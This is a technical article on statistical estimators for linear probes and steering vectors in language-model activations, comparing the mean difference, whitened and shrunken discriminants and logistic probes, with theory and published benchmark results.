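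Without labels, a researcher can only measure the total covariance Σₕ, which includes the difference between the classes. As before, Σₕ = Σ + cδδᵀ, where c = π(1 − π) and π is the share of positives. The Sherman–Morrison identity, which gives the inverse of a matrix after adding a product such as cδδᵀ, leads to

(Σₕ + λI)⁻¹δ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ / (1 + c δᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹δ).

The denominator is a scalar, so dividing by it doesn't change the direction, whatever the λ. For the eight points, Σₕ⁻¹δ is (0.22, 1.78), which is the discriminant (0.5, 4) divided by 2.25. *Minimally Informed Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Heintz, Francart and Bertrand, 2023) uses this identity to compute a discriminant from unlabelled data when the direction of the mean difference is known.

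The identity requires the same δ on both sides, and in practice the researcher has δ̂ = δ + ε. Whitening with Σₕ then divides the true part by the denominator but leaves the error nearly unchanged:

(Σₕ + λI)⁻¹δ̂ ≈ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(ε + δ/(1 + c δᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹δ)).

Heintz and colleagues accordingly find that errors do more harm when the classes are well separated and less when one class is rare. In the earlier case with 64 examples per class, a round covariance and ‖δ‖ = 5, using the within-class covariance gives an AUROC of 0.92. Using the total covariance of a balanced unlabelled set divides the true part by 7.25 and lowers the AUROC to 0.59. If only 1% of the unlabelled texts are positive, the total covariance gives an AUROC of 0.88.

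This problem does not arise when Σₕ and δ̂ come from the same labelled examples, because the total covariance then contains δ̂ itself. It also does not arise when all the additional examples belong to one known class, such as the many negatives in Tyagi and Heimersheim's study, and the researcher subtracts their own mean from them.

The clearest published use of label-free covariance is in brain–computer interfaces. *UMM* (Sosulski and Tangermann, 2023) decodes which letter a person is attending to while groups of letters flash on a screen. For each candidate letter, the method computes the mean difference that would result if that letter were the target, whitens it with the total covariance, and selects the letter with the largest whitened distance. The covariance pools the current trial with all earlier ones and needs no labels. On one dataset of 25 participants, the method identified 3,651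 of 3,654 letters. *Exploring new territory* (2024) applies the same method to another type of visual stimulus.

In *Introducing Block-Toeplitz Covariance Matrices to Remaster Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2022), Sosulski and Tangermann assume that background brain activity has stable statistics over a short recording. This gives the covariance a repeating structure with far fewer unknowns. The performance of a classifier with this structure remained almost stable with thousands of features, while ordinary shrinkage deteriorated quickly. Language-model probes can't use the same structure because the coordinates of an activation have no time order.

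With language models, the covariance of general text may also differ from that of the task, because general text varies in topic, style and format, while the prompts for one task may share a template and vary in other ways. In the earlier truth example, the nuisance feature spreads the activations along (1, 1). Suppose the general text varies to the same extent along (1, −1) instead. Whitening with its covariance gives the direction (5, 4), which has a separation of 0.79 on the task, compared with 1.34 for the mean difference.

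Unlabelled activations should therefore come from prompts like those the probe will be used on, at the same layer and token position. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) takes a related approach with labelled examples of other concepts. It removes the components of a steering vector that lie along directions where those examples vary more than examples of the target concept do.

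A covariance from general text can also serve as a shrinkage target alongside τI, so that the task data limit its influence. *Multi-Target Shrinkage* (Bartz, Höhne and Müller, 2014) computes weights for several targets at once and gives little weight to a target that is far from the sample estimate relative to that estimate's sampling error. The weights minimise the same squared error as Ledoit–Wolf and are likewise chosen without using δ̂, so cross-validation on the task is a better guide when there are enough labelled examples.

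## What a logistic probe estimates when the classes are separable

Most published probes come from logistic regression, which has no closed-form solution. It models the probability that an activation h is positive as 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))), where w is the probe direction and b an intercept. With yᵢ = 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, it minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (κ/2)‖w‖².

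The quantity yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b) is the margin of example i, which is positive when the probe classifies the example correctly. The last term is an optional penalty of strength κ on the length of w. The same examples can give a probe close to the mean difference or very different from it, depending on κ.

### The logistic direction with plenty of data

In the Gaussian model, the log ratio of the two class densities is (Σ⁻¹δ)·h plus a constant, so the true class probability is exactly logistic in h, with w = Σ⁻¹δ. Given unlimited data, unpenalized logistic regression recovers the linear discriminant.

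With limited data the two methods differ. Mai and Liao (2020), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, let d and N grow in proportion. The unpenalised logistic solution, where it exists, still points along Σ⁻¹δ on average, but it varies more around that direction than the plain discriminant does. They prove that squared loss, which gives the discriminant, has the lowest error of all the smooth convex losses they consider, both without a penalty and when each loss has its best ridge penalty. Their proof assumes that the eigenvalues of Σ stay bounded as d grows, which is doubtful for activations with a few dominant directions.

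### When the fit has no finite solution

Suppose some w and b give every training example a positive margin. Doubling both doubles every margin and lowers every term of the loss. Repeated doubling drives the loss toward zero, so no finite w minimises it. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) cites Albert and Anderson's result that a finite solution exists if and only if every boundary leaves at least one example strictly on the wrong side.

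The earlier eight-point example narrowly fails this condition. The line h₂ = 0.5 passes through points of both classes, but no point lies on the wrong side of it.

Separation is common well beyond the d + 1 points for which it is guaranteed. Thomas Cover showed that with balanced random labels, it remains almost certain in high dimensions up to about N = 2d, or 8,192 examples at d = 4,096. Candès and Sur prove that the limit is higher when the labels depend on the features. Applying their geometric argument to two balanced Gaussian classes puts the limit at about 9,600 examples for a best possible separation Δ of 1, 15,000 for 2 and 290,000 for 5. Class imbalance also raises the limit, to about 16,000 when 90% of the examples belong to one class and the classes do not differ at all.

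Published probes are usually well within this range. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six datasets at 28 layers each, and a linear classifier separated the training examples perfectly in 152 of the 168 cases. Some fits stopped before converging, so the true number may be higher.

### Gradient descent and the maximum margin

On separable data, gradient descent on the unpenalised loss increases the length of w without limit, but the direction of w converges. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that it converges to the maximum-margin direction. This is the direction of a hard-margin support vector machine, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

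Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the vectors yᵢhᵢ to w. Once the margins are large, each example's weight is roughly e^(−margin), so an example with a margin of 10 counts about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 15. As w grows, the gaps between margins widen, until only the examples with the smallest margins, the support vectors, matter. The direction of w then becomes a combination of their vectors yᵢhᵢ with non-negative weights, which is the form of the maximum-margin solution.

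(The theorem treats the intercept as the weight of an extra coordinate that always equals 1. The limit then minimises ‖w‖² + b² rather than ‖w‖², so it can differ slightly from the usual support vector machine.)

The direction of w converges very slowly. After t steps, the length of w is proportional to log t, and the distance of its direction from the limit is usually proportional to 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from 1,000 to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes w in late training as growing longer while slowly rotating towards the maximum-margin direction.

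Ji and Telgarsky (2018) extend the result to partly separable data. The solution diverges along the maximum-margin direction of the separable part, while a finite offset fits the remaining examples. In the eight-point example, the weight on the second coordinate grows without limit and the weight on the first settles at about 0.45. The direction of the weight vector therefore tends to (0, 1), which has a separation of 2, compared with 2.24 for the discriminant.

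### From a strong penalty to a weak one

Any positive κ restores a finite solution. To see what a strong penalty does, start from w = 0 and b = 0, where the predicted probability is one half for every example. The gradient of the average loss with respect to w is then

−(1/2N) Σᵢ yᵢhᵢ = −δ̂/4,

because with balanced classes the sum equals Nδ̂/2. The first step of gradient descent from zero therefore goes exactly along the mean difference. A large κ keeps w so short that the gradient of the loss hardly changes from this value. The minimum lies where the penalty's gradient κw balances it, which gives w ≈ δ̂/(4κ). With unequal classes, the result is still proportional to δ̂, provided that the intercept is free of the penalty and can fit the class proportions.

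A somewhat weaker penalty allows larger scores, and the curvature of the loss begins to matter. Near zero the logistic loss is almost quadratic with curvature 1/4, so the minimum satisfies

(Σ̂ₕ + 4κI)w ≈ δ̂,

where Σ̂ₕ is the total covariance of the same training examples. Using the total instead of the within-class covariance leaves the direction unchanged here, so the logistic probe approximately coincides with the member of the ridge family at λ = 4κ.

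As κ falls further and the predictions become confident, the quadratic approximation fails, but Mai and Liao show that the solution still behaves like (κI + θΣ)⁻¹ applied to a noisy version of δ. For the logistic loss, θ is an effective curvature that is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the probe becomes more confident. Fitting a logistic probe therefore involves a form of whitening, even though the fit never computes an inverse covariance.

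Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003) proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that, on separable data, the penalised solution tends to the maximum-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero. A negligible penalty therefore leads to the same direction as running gradient descent indefinitely without one.

### When every example is a support vector

The maximum-margin direction depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, but in high dimensions every example can be equally near, which can connect this direction to the ridge family. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020) prove in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* that for Gaussian classes with enough dimensions and a small enough separation, it is very likely that every training example is a support vector.

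Independent activations are nearly perpendicular when their variance is spread over many dimensions. Each example then has a large component that the others lack, so changing w along that component adjusts the example's score with little effect on the rest. The shortest w with a margin of at least 1 for every example therefore gives each a margin of exactly 1, since a larger margin would only make w longer. Least-squares interpolation, which finds the shortest w that reproduces all the labels exactly, has the same solution.

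With an intercept, this solution is the ridge limit from the discussion of unshrunk discriminants, the direction along which all training examples of a class have the same score. In the earlier four-point example, the maximum-margin direction and the ridge limit are both (0, 0, 1).

For a round covariance, one condition of the theorem is d > 10N log N + N − 1, which allows at most 89 examples at d = 4,096. A second condition limits the length of δ. For other covariances, the theorem requires that no direction account for a large share of the variance. The earlier case with ten dominant directions fails this requirement, but the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. A researcher can check real data directly by writing the interpolating w as a weighted sum of the training activations. If every positive example has a positive weight and every negative example has a negative weight, w is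 also the maximum-margin direction.

Wang and Thrampoulidis compare interpolation with an averaging estimator, the mean of yᵢhᵢ, which for balanced classes is half the mean difference. Averaging has the lowest error bound when no direction dominates the covariance. Interpolation can do better when one direction has far more variance than the others and the classes differ along another direction. In simulations with 30 examples, they made the largest eigenvalue ten times the sum of the rest. Some ridge penalty reduced the error with 75 or 100 dimensions, but with many more dimensions any penalty raised it. In one such setting, interpolation also had lower error than the maximum-margin classifier, so these two solutions need not coincide when a single direction dominates.

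### Standardisation, stopping and the optimiser

Researchers often standardise activations before fitting a logistic probe, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation sⱼ. This changes the direction that a strong penalty produces. The weights on the standardised activations are proportional to δ̂ⱼ/sⱼ, and converting them for use on the original activations divides by sⱼ again, giving δ̂ⱼ/sⱼ². This is the independence rule studied by Bickel and Levina, except that sⱼ² is the total variance rather than the within-class variance.

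In the eight-point example, the two coordinates have total variances of 5 and 0.5. A strongly penalised probe on the raw activations has direction (2, 1) and separation 1.24. After standardisation, the same method gives the direction (0.4, 2) in the original coordinates and a separation of 2.19, almost as high as the discriminant's 2.24. A ridge penalty on standardised coordinates amounts to shrinking the covariance towards its diagonal instead of towards τI.

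Without standardisation, a fixed penalty has the same scale problem as a fixed λ. The default in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, corresponds to κ = 1/N. With 1,000 examples, this makes λ = 4κ about 0.4τ in Llama-3.1-8B but at most a millionth of τ in Gemma-3-12B.

Early stopping acts much like a penalty, because gradient descent starts along the mean difference and only slowly approaches the maximum margin. As w grows, each misclassified validation example adds more to the loss, so validation loss can rise while accuracy improves. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier whose validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs (passes through the data) 50 and 4,000, while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Validation error or AUROC is therefore a better guide than validation loss to when to stop training a probe.

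The optimiser also affects the result. Adam rescales the step for each coordinate, so its first step from zero changes all coordinates by nearly the same amount and follows the signs of δ̂ rather than δ̂ itself. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs.

A result such as "the trained probe beat the mean difference" is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states the penalty and how it scales with N, how the features were treated, the optimiser and the stopping rule.

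### A logistic probe with a tuned penalty

Gao and colleagues show how much the penalty matters. Their method, RAPTOR, standardises the activations and fits a logistic probe at each of 100 penalties. With 1,000 training examples, the penalties range from κ = 10 to 0.00001. RAPTOR selects the penalty with the highest validation accuracy, choosing the stronger one in a tie, and refits the probe on the training and validation examples together. It then converts the weights back to the original coordinates, scales them to length 1, and uses them as both probe and steering vector.

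The experiments cover every layer of six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on six datasets with five random splits each. One baseline is the same logistic probe with a fixed penalty of κ = 1/N. Another is the mean difference of the raw activations, with a threshold halfway between the class means. The more elaborate baselines are xRFM, which is nonlinear, and GCS, which represents a concept as a distribution over directions.

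| Method | Accuracy at the best layer | Accuracy averaged over layers | Median stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, tuned penalty | 86.6% | 81.9% | 0.90 |
| Logistic, fixed penalty | 83.6% | 78.3% | 0.81 |
| Mean difference | 82.7% | 74.7% | 0.99 |
| xRFM | 86.4% | 81.9% | 0.70 |
| GCS | 84.9% | 78.5% | 0.95 |

The two logistic probes differ only in the penalty, which accounts for 3 percentage points at the best layer. On one dataset of common claims, the penalty determines whether the logistic probe is more accurate than the mean difference, which averaged 69.9% across six models. The fixed-penalty probe was less accurate in all six, averaging 67.1%, while the tuned probe was more accurate in all six, averaging 73.4%.

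We cannot attribute the tuned probe's advantage over the mean difference to the penalty alone, because the two methods also differ in standardisation and in how they set the threshold. The study's baselines also do not include a closed-form shrunken discriminant, so the study does not show whether logistic loss has any advantage over one.

To measure stability, Gao and colleagues refitted each method 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the examples, and averaged the absolute cosines between the resulting directions. The table gives the median over 18 combinations of model and dataset. These values look high partly because any two runs share about four fifths of their examples. Even if the classes did not differ, the mean difference would have a stability of about 0.80.

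Their theory splits the learned direction into a component of length a along the true direction and a perpendicular error of length e. As in the split-half formula, the expected cosine between directions from two independent samples is then roughly

a²/(a² + e²).

A suitable penalty raises this value by reducing the error relative to the signal. In the theory, accuracy also depends on the learned direction only through a/e, so the penalty that gives the most accurate probe also gives the most stable one. In the measurements, however, the mean difference was the most stable method and the least accurate. The theory assumes equal variance in every direction. When the variance is uneven, the mean difference can be stable but point away from the discriminant.

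For steering, Gao and colleagues calculate the push that brings the probe's predicted probability to 0.9999, or to 0.0001 when steering away from a concept. The reported success rate of 100% follows from this calculation and does not show that the text changed as intended. In one of their examples, steering towards hate speech produced a sentence praising diverse perspectives.

In a separate test, a language model judged completions of neutral film-review prompts. On the 160 cases with valid outputs in every condition, target sentiment averaged 1.74 out of 10 without steering, 2.14 with GCS and 2.88 with the tuned probe. Output quality was nearly the same for GCS and the tuned probe. The test did not include the mean difference, so we can't tell from it whether the mean difference or the tuned probe steers better.

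## Predicting whether whitening will help

Whitening changes how much the errors in δ̂ affect a probe, and it adds the errors in Σ̂. If the researcher knows Σ exactly, only the first effect remains, and a short calculation shows whether whitening helps.

### Whitening with a known covariance

When Σ is known, the earlier formula for the plain discriminant loses its factor √(1 − ρ), which came from errors in Σ̂. The separation is therefore

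d′ ≈ Δ² / √(Δ² + 2d/n).

The numerator is the gap between the class scores, and 2d/n is the part of the score's variance that comes from errors in δ̂. With whitening, each eigenvector adds 2/n to that part regardless of its variance e, whereas with the mean difference it adds (2/n)e². Whitening therefore reduces the effect of errors along high-variance directions and gives errors along low-variance directions more relative weight.

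Two cases with d = 4,096 and n = 64 show the consequences.

- **Case A.** One nuisance direction has variance 400 and all others have variance 1. The mean difference δ has length 5 along the nuisance direction and length 5 along a quiet one.
- **Case B.** Fifty directions have variance 25 and all others have variance 1. The mean difference has length 20 and lies along one of the fifty.

| Case and direction | Gap between class scores | Score variance due to δ | Score variance due to errors in δ̂ | d′ | AUROC |
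|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mean difference | 50 | 10,025 | 5,128 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| A, whitened | 25.1 | 25.1 | 128 | 2.03 | 0.92 |
| B, mean difference | 400 | 10,000 | 1,103 | 3.80 | 0.996 |
| B, whitened | 16 | 16 | 128 | 1.33 | 0.83 |

In case A, nearly all the variance of the unwhitened score comes from the nuisance direction. Whitening divides that direction's weight by 400 and loses only half of the gap. More labels would not raise the mean difference's AUROC above 0.64, because δ itself has a component along the nuisance direction. If δ had no such component, sampling error along that direction would still limit the AUROC to 0.60 at n = 64, but the AUROC would approach 0.9998 as n grew.

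In case B, the loud direction carries the signal. Whitening divides the gap by 25, but the errors along the 4,046 quiet directions add about 126 to the score's variance with or without whitening. This is about 1% of the total variance for the mean difference and 88% for the whitened direction. Whitening can therefore make a probe worse even when the covariance estimate is perfect.

Noise accumulation can also ruin the whitened direction. Chen and Tang credit Shao and colleagues with proving that the discriminant can become no better than guessing even when Σ is known. By the formula, this happens when Δ² is much smaller than √(2d/n), which is 11.3 in these cases.

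### Where the mean difference lies

With unlimited data, whitening never lowers the separation. Fan, Feng and Tong (2010), in *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space*, measure its benefit by the ratio of the squared separations with and without whitening,

(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)(δᵀΣδ) / ‖δ‖⁴.

The ratio is at least 1, and equals 1 only when δ is an eigenvector of Σ. It is about 100 in case A, where whitening raises the best possible separation tenfold. In case B, δ is an eigenvector, so whitening cannot improve the separation and can only magnify errors.

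Fan and colleagues also consider a δ spread equally over all eigenvectors. The ratio is then the average eigenvalue times the average inverse eigenvalue. If half of the eigenvalues are ten times the other half, the ratio is about 3. An error rate of 30.9% without whitening would then fall to about 19%. (The paper gives 6.7%, because it multiplies the separation by 3 instead of by √3.)

For such an evenly spread δ, whitening with the true covariance also never loses when δ̂ contains sampling error. Let L be the squared length of δ, and let h be the average of 1/e over the eigenvalues. The squared separations are

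- L² / (L/h + 2d/(nh²)) with whitening, and
- L² / (L·avg(e) + 2d·avg(e²)/n) with the mean difference.

The harmonic mean 1/h never exceeds avg(e), and 1/h² never exceeds avg(e²), so neither term in the first denominator exceeds its counterpart in the second. A loss like the one in case B therefore requires δ to lie disproportionately along loud directions. In case B, all of δ's squared length lies along the fifty loud directions, compared with about 1.2% for a randomly oriented δ.

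### Which variances a small sample can reveal

In practice, the researcher has to learn the loud directions from N examples. Statisticians study this problem with a spiked covariance, in which a few eigenvalues stand above a flat background. Set the background to 1, and let ℓ be the variance of a single loud direction and ρ = d/N. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the classical limits. If ℓ is greater than 1 + √ρ, the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the others and tends to

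ℓ(1 + ρ/(ℓ − 1)).

The squared cosine between its eigenvector and the true one tends to

(1 − ρ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + ρ/(ℓ − 1)).

If ℓ is below the threshold, the leading sample eigenvector becomes perpendicular to the true direction and contains no information about it. *Sparse PCA* (2024) calls this change the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition.

In 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is 6.7 times the background variance with 128 examples and 3.9 times with 500. The table shows how many examples the formulas require at this dimension.

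| True variance ÷ background | N at which detection begins | N for a squared cosine of 0.5 | N for a squared cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | about 12,300 | about 78,000 |
| 5 | 256 | about 1,500 | about 12,000 |
| 25 | fewer than 10 | about 185 | about 1,600 |
| 400 | fewer than 10 | about 10 | about 93 |

A few directions with very high variance can therefore be learned from far fewer than d examples. When ℓ is large, the squared cosine is roughly 1/(1 + d/(Nℓ)), so increasing the variance tenfold helps about as much as increasing the number of examples tenfold. *Asymptotics of Empirical Eigen-structure for Ultra-high Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model* (2015) likewise identifies N, d and the size of the leading eigenvalues as the quantities that matter.

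If the background eigenvalues are roughly equal, whitening requires only their average, so it doesn't matter that the background eigenvectors are unknown. If the eigenvalues decline gradually, many directions differ in variance by factors of two or three, and a few hundred examples are too few to tell these directions apart.

### The error along the ridge family

Dobriban and Wager combine the errors in the means and the covariance in one theorem, which gives the classification error at every λ. They define δ as half of the difference between the class means. In this article's notation, α² is therefore the expected value of ‖δ‖²/4. Three averages describe the sample:

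- M is the average of 1/(ê + λ) over all d eigenvalues ê of Σ̂, including the zeros.
- V is the average of 1/(ê + λ) over the N eigenvalues of the N × N matrix of inner products between the deviations, scaled in the same way as Σ̂.
- V′ is the average of 1/(ê + λ)² over the same N eigenvalues.

With equal classes, the error rate tends to Φ(−Θ), where

Θ = α²λMV / √(α²(V − λV′)/ρ + V′/V² − 1).

The numerator is proportional to the gap between the class scores. Under the root, the first term is the score variance that would remain if δ were known, and V′/V² − 1 is the variance due to errors in δ̂. The separation d′ is 2Θ, and the AUROC is Φ(√2·Θ).

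A second way of writing the theorem is easier to interpret. Let q = 1/V, which in the limit solves

q = λ + (q/N) Σᵢ eᵢ/(eᵢ + q),

where the sum runs over the true eigenvalues eᵢ. The estimated direction then behaves like a direction computed from the true covariance with a larger ridge q in place of λ, except that the separation is also multiplied by √(1 − g), with

g = (1/N) Σᵢ (eᵢ/(eᵢ + q))².

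For a particular δ, the same random-matrix calculation gives

d′ ≈ √(1 − g) · δᵀ(Σ + qI)⁻¹δ / √(δᵀΣ(Σ + qI)⁻²δ + 4g).

When N is much smaller than d, q is roughly λ plus the total variance of the quiet directions divided by N. With 128 examples, q is about 33 in case A and 39 in case B, even though λ is only τ. Directions with variances well below q all get nearly the same weight, so a small sample limits the effect of whitening.

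| Case | Mean difference | Whitened with known Σ | Shrunk with Σ̂ from the same 128 examples, λ = τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.996 | 0.83 | 0.995 |

In case A, the shrunken estimate reduces the weight of the nuisance direction 13-fold instead of 400-fold, which is still enough to get most of the benefit. In case B, it reduces the weight of the signal direction only 1.6-fold instead of 25-fold, so it loses almost nothing. With so few examples, shrunken whitening is safer than it appears from the calculation with a known covariance.

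The risk in case B grows when the researcher has few labels but a very accurate covariance, for instance one estimated from many unlabelled activations. With little shrinkage, the AUROC would then be close to 0.83. A moderate ridge still helps, since the true covariance with λ = τ gives 0.96.

### How much shrinkage prevents the collapse

Without shrinkage, the probe collapses near N = d. Dobriban and Wager's formula shows how quickly a ridge repairs this. For a round covariance, the separation has one factor for the cost of estimating the means and another for the cost of estimating the covariance. At N = d, the covariance factor is

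2[λ(λ + 4)]^¼ / (√λ + √(λ + 4)), with τ = 1.

The middle column of the table gives this factor. The last column applies the theorem to one of their correlated examples, in which the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring coordinates and decays with distance, and α is 1.

| λ/τ | Share of separation kept, round covariance | Error rate, correlated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 43% | 3.4% |
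| 0.1 | 68% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 92% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 27.5% |
| Mean difference | 100% | 37.9% |

When the covariance is round, any λ of at least τ repairs most of the damage. In the correlated example, sums of neighbouring coordinates vary widely and their differences vary little, so much of the separation between the classes lies in low-variance directions. The ridge estimator then performs badly as λ approaches zero or infinity, but a small positive λ comes close to the best possible error of 0.1%. Dobriban and Wager simulated similar correlated examples with 500 variables and 500 training examples, and their formula matched the simulated error rates.

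The best λ also depends on the strength of the signal. In ridge regression, it tends to zero as the signal grows. In classification, it tends to a value determined by the eigenvalues and d/N, because a stronger signal does not reduce the errors in Σ̂. In another of their correlated examples, the best λ rises with signal strength. A likely reason is that the error in δ̂ is largest along the high-variance directions, so when the signal is weak, it helps to suppress those directions strongly by using a small λ.

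Neither d/N nor the condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue) is enough to predict whether whitening will help. Dobriban and Wager compare a covariance from a binary tree, used in population genetics, with one whose eigenvalues follow an exponential distribution. The two covariances have similar condition numbers, and the best possible error is set to 1% for both, but regularized discriminant analysis does far worse in the exponential case.

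### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that δ has independent random coordinates with mean zero and equal variance. On average, such a δ is equally large along loud and quiet directions, which excludes both case A and case B. If a behaviour's δ lies mainly along loud directions, the theorem will make whitening look better than it is.

It also requires all eigenvalues of Σ to stay between two positive constants as d and N grow in proportion. Chen and Tang point out that this rules out strong spikes. The version of the formula for a particular δ can handle a single spike, but the result for one sample can differ from the average. In case A, for example, the mean difference has an AUROC of about 0.77 instead of 0.61 if sampling error reduces its nuisance component by one standard error.

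### When the mean difference is best

For two balanced Gaussian clusters with spherical covariances, the best ridge penalty λ is infinite, which makes the mean difference the best member of the family. *The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) derives this result for squared loss and hinge loss at every ratio of examples to dimensions. Dobriban and Wager's formula is consistent with this, since its covariance factor tends to 1 as λ grows.

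*Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo, 2023) tests how far the result depends on the Gaussian assumption. It gives each example its own random variance, which produces heavy tails while keeping the overall covariance isotropic. The best ridge penalty is then finite, even for balanced classes. One reason is that the mean difference weights all examples equally, whereas squared loss with a finite ridge penalty gives less weight to examples far from the centre.

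The best ridge was also finite when the classes were unbalanced, even if they were Gaussian. This exception probably comes from the threshold. As the ridge grows, the scores shrink towards zero while the intercept still reflects the class proportions, so the classifier eventually assigns everything to the larger class. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so judging the probe by AUROC would avoid this problem.

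Uneven variances can also make a smaller ridge better. Wang and Thrampoulidis simulated 100 examples in 200 dimensions and kept the total variance fixed. The error kept falling as the ridge grew when the variances were equal, but it fell and then rose when one irrelevant direction held a large share of the variance.

For unshrunk whitening with N > d, Dobriban and Wager compare the worst cases of the two estimators. Suppose the eigenvalues average 1 and lie between k₁ and k₂. Whitening does worst with a round covariance, as noted earlier, while the mean difference does worst when the eigenvalues are as spread out as possible. The mean difference has the better worst case if

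α² + 1 > (1 − ρ)(k₁ + k₂ − k₁k₂).

With twice as many examples as dimensions and eigenvalues between 0.1 and 10, whitening has the better worst case when ‖δ‖ is below about 3.8, even without shrinkage.

### How uneven activations are

Activation variance can be spread evenly across directions or concentrated in a few, depending on the model, the layer and the token position. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, recorded activations from the middle layer of ten models on Wikipedia text. The first principal component, the direction of largest variance, accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

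Massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, make these shares so large. In Llama-3.1-8B, they occur mainly at the first position of the text, and leaving out that position reduced the share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share remained at 99.7% even without that position. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component accounted for much less of the variance at the final layer than in the middle.

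Most probes read a later token, so the 3% figure is more relevant for Llama. A direction with 3% of the variance still has about 125 times the average variance of the remaining directions, and by the spike formulas, a few dozen examples should be enough to detect it. In Qwen, the ratio exceeds a million. Such a spectrum violates the bounded-eigenvalue assumption and makes λ = τ far too large for the other directions, as in the earlier case of a single dominant direction.

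*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds a similar divide between models. In some, one or two components account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers, while others need hundreds of components at every depth. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach absolute values of around 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B.

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measures individual coordinates and reports a milder concentration of variance. On 2,048 token activations from 100 prompts, the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and the top five held about 19%. The first principal component always holds at least as much variance as the largest coordinate, so these figures are lower limits on how uneven the spectrum is. The nuisance direction in case A holds 8.9% of the total variance, so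 case A's spectrum is not extreme.

All three studies pool tokens from general text. Activations that a probe reads at one position in one prompt template may have a different spectrum, because they lack much of the variation between positions and topics. The researcher therefore needs to compute the eigenvalues from the probe's own data.

The eigenvalues also do not show where δ lies. A simple check is to divide the gap between the classes along each leading eigenvector by the standard deviation along it. The result is 0.25 for the nuisance direction in case A and 4 for the signal direction in case B, with a standard error of about 0.18 at n = 64. Contrasts in topic or style may be closer to case B, because both also vary widely in ordinary text.

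### Five predictions

1. **Unshrunk whitening collapses near N = d.** Held-out AUROC should fall towards chance as the number of training examples approaches the dimension, and recover on either side. The mean difference should show no such dip on the same data.

2. **Most reasonable amounts of shrinkage recover the loss.** Near N = d, values of λ from about 0.1τ to 10τ should do much better than λ = 0. The best value within that range should vary between datasets, and the range itself may fail when one direction dominates τ.

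3. **Shrunken whitening helps a probe when a few loud directions carry nuisance, and hurts when they carry the signal.** The gains can be large even when N is far below d. The losses should be small when Σ̂ comes from the same few examples as δ̂, and larger when the covariance is accurate but the labels are few.

4. **The ratio d/n alone does not decide which estimator is better.** Cases A and B have the same dimension and the same number of examples, but whitening with the true covariance helps in one and hurts in the other. Datasets with similar d/n should therefore differ in whether whitening helps, depending on the eigenvalues and the position of δ.

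5. **For steering, more data do not make whitening better, unless the mean difference carries a confound.** As n grows, δ̂ approaches δ, while the whitened direction approaches Σ⁻¹δ, which in general moves the activations in other directions too. If whitening helps steering at all, it should help most in small samples, where it can remove sampling error along loud directions. In the earlier case where ten directions hold half of the variance, removing those directions would raise the cosine with δ from 0.40 to 0.53 at n = 64, and this advantage would fade as n grew. A confound in δ does not fade with more data, so whitening can keep its advantage if the confound also varies within each class.

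## How the predictions fare in published probing results

None of the studies below was designed to test the predictions, and most compare a few estimators at a single sample size. Still, several of their side experiments are relevant to the four predictions about probes.

### Raw and shrunken inverses

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) directly compares ways to invert the covariance in HERALD, a detector of harmful prompts. HERALD computes a harm direction for each layer from activations at the prompt's last token. For a new prompt, it takes the cosine between the activation and the direction at each layer. It condenses these scores into seven numbers, such as the final score and the layer where the scores first become high, and a small neural network uses them to classify the prompt.

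Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on WildGuardMix, a labelled collection, and averaged its F1 over eight benchmarks. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts flagged) into one score out of 100. The table shows F1 for each direction, and the last column gives the results with only 100 training examples.

| Direction | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 100 examples |
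|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 | – |
| Mean difference | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 | – |
| LDA, raw inverse | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| LDA, variances only | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| LDA, fixed ridge (λ = 0.01) | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| LDA, Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |

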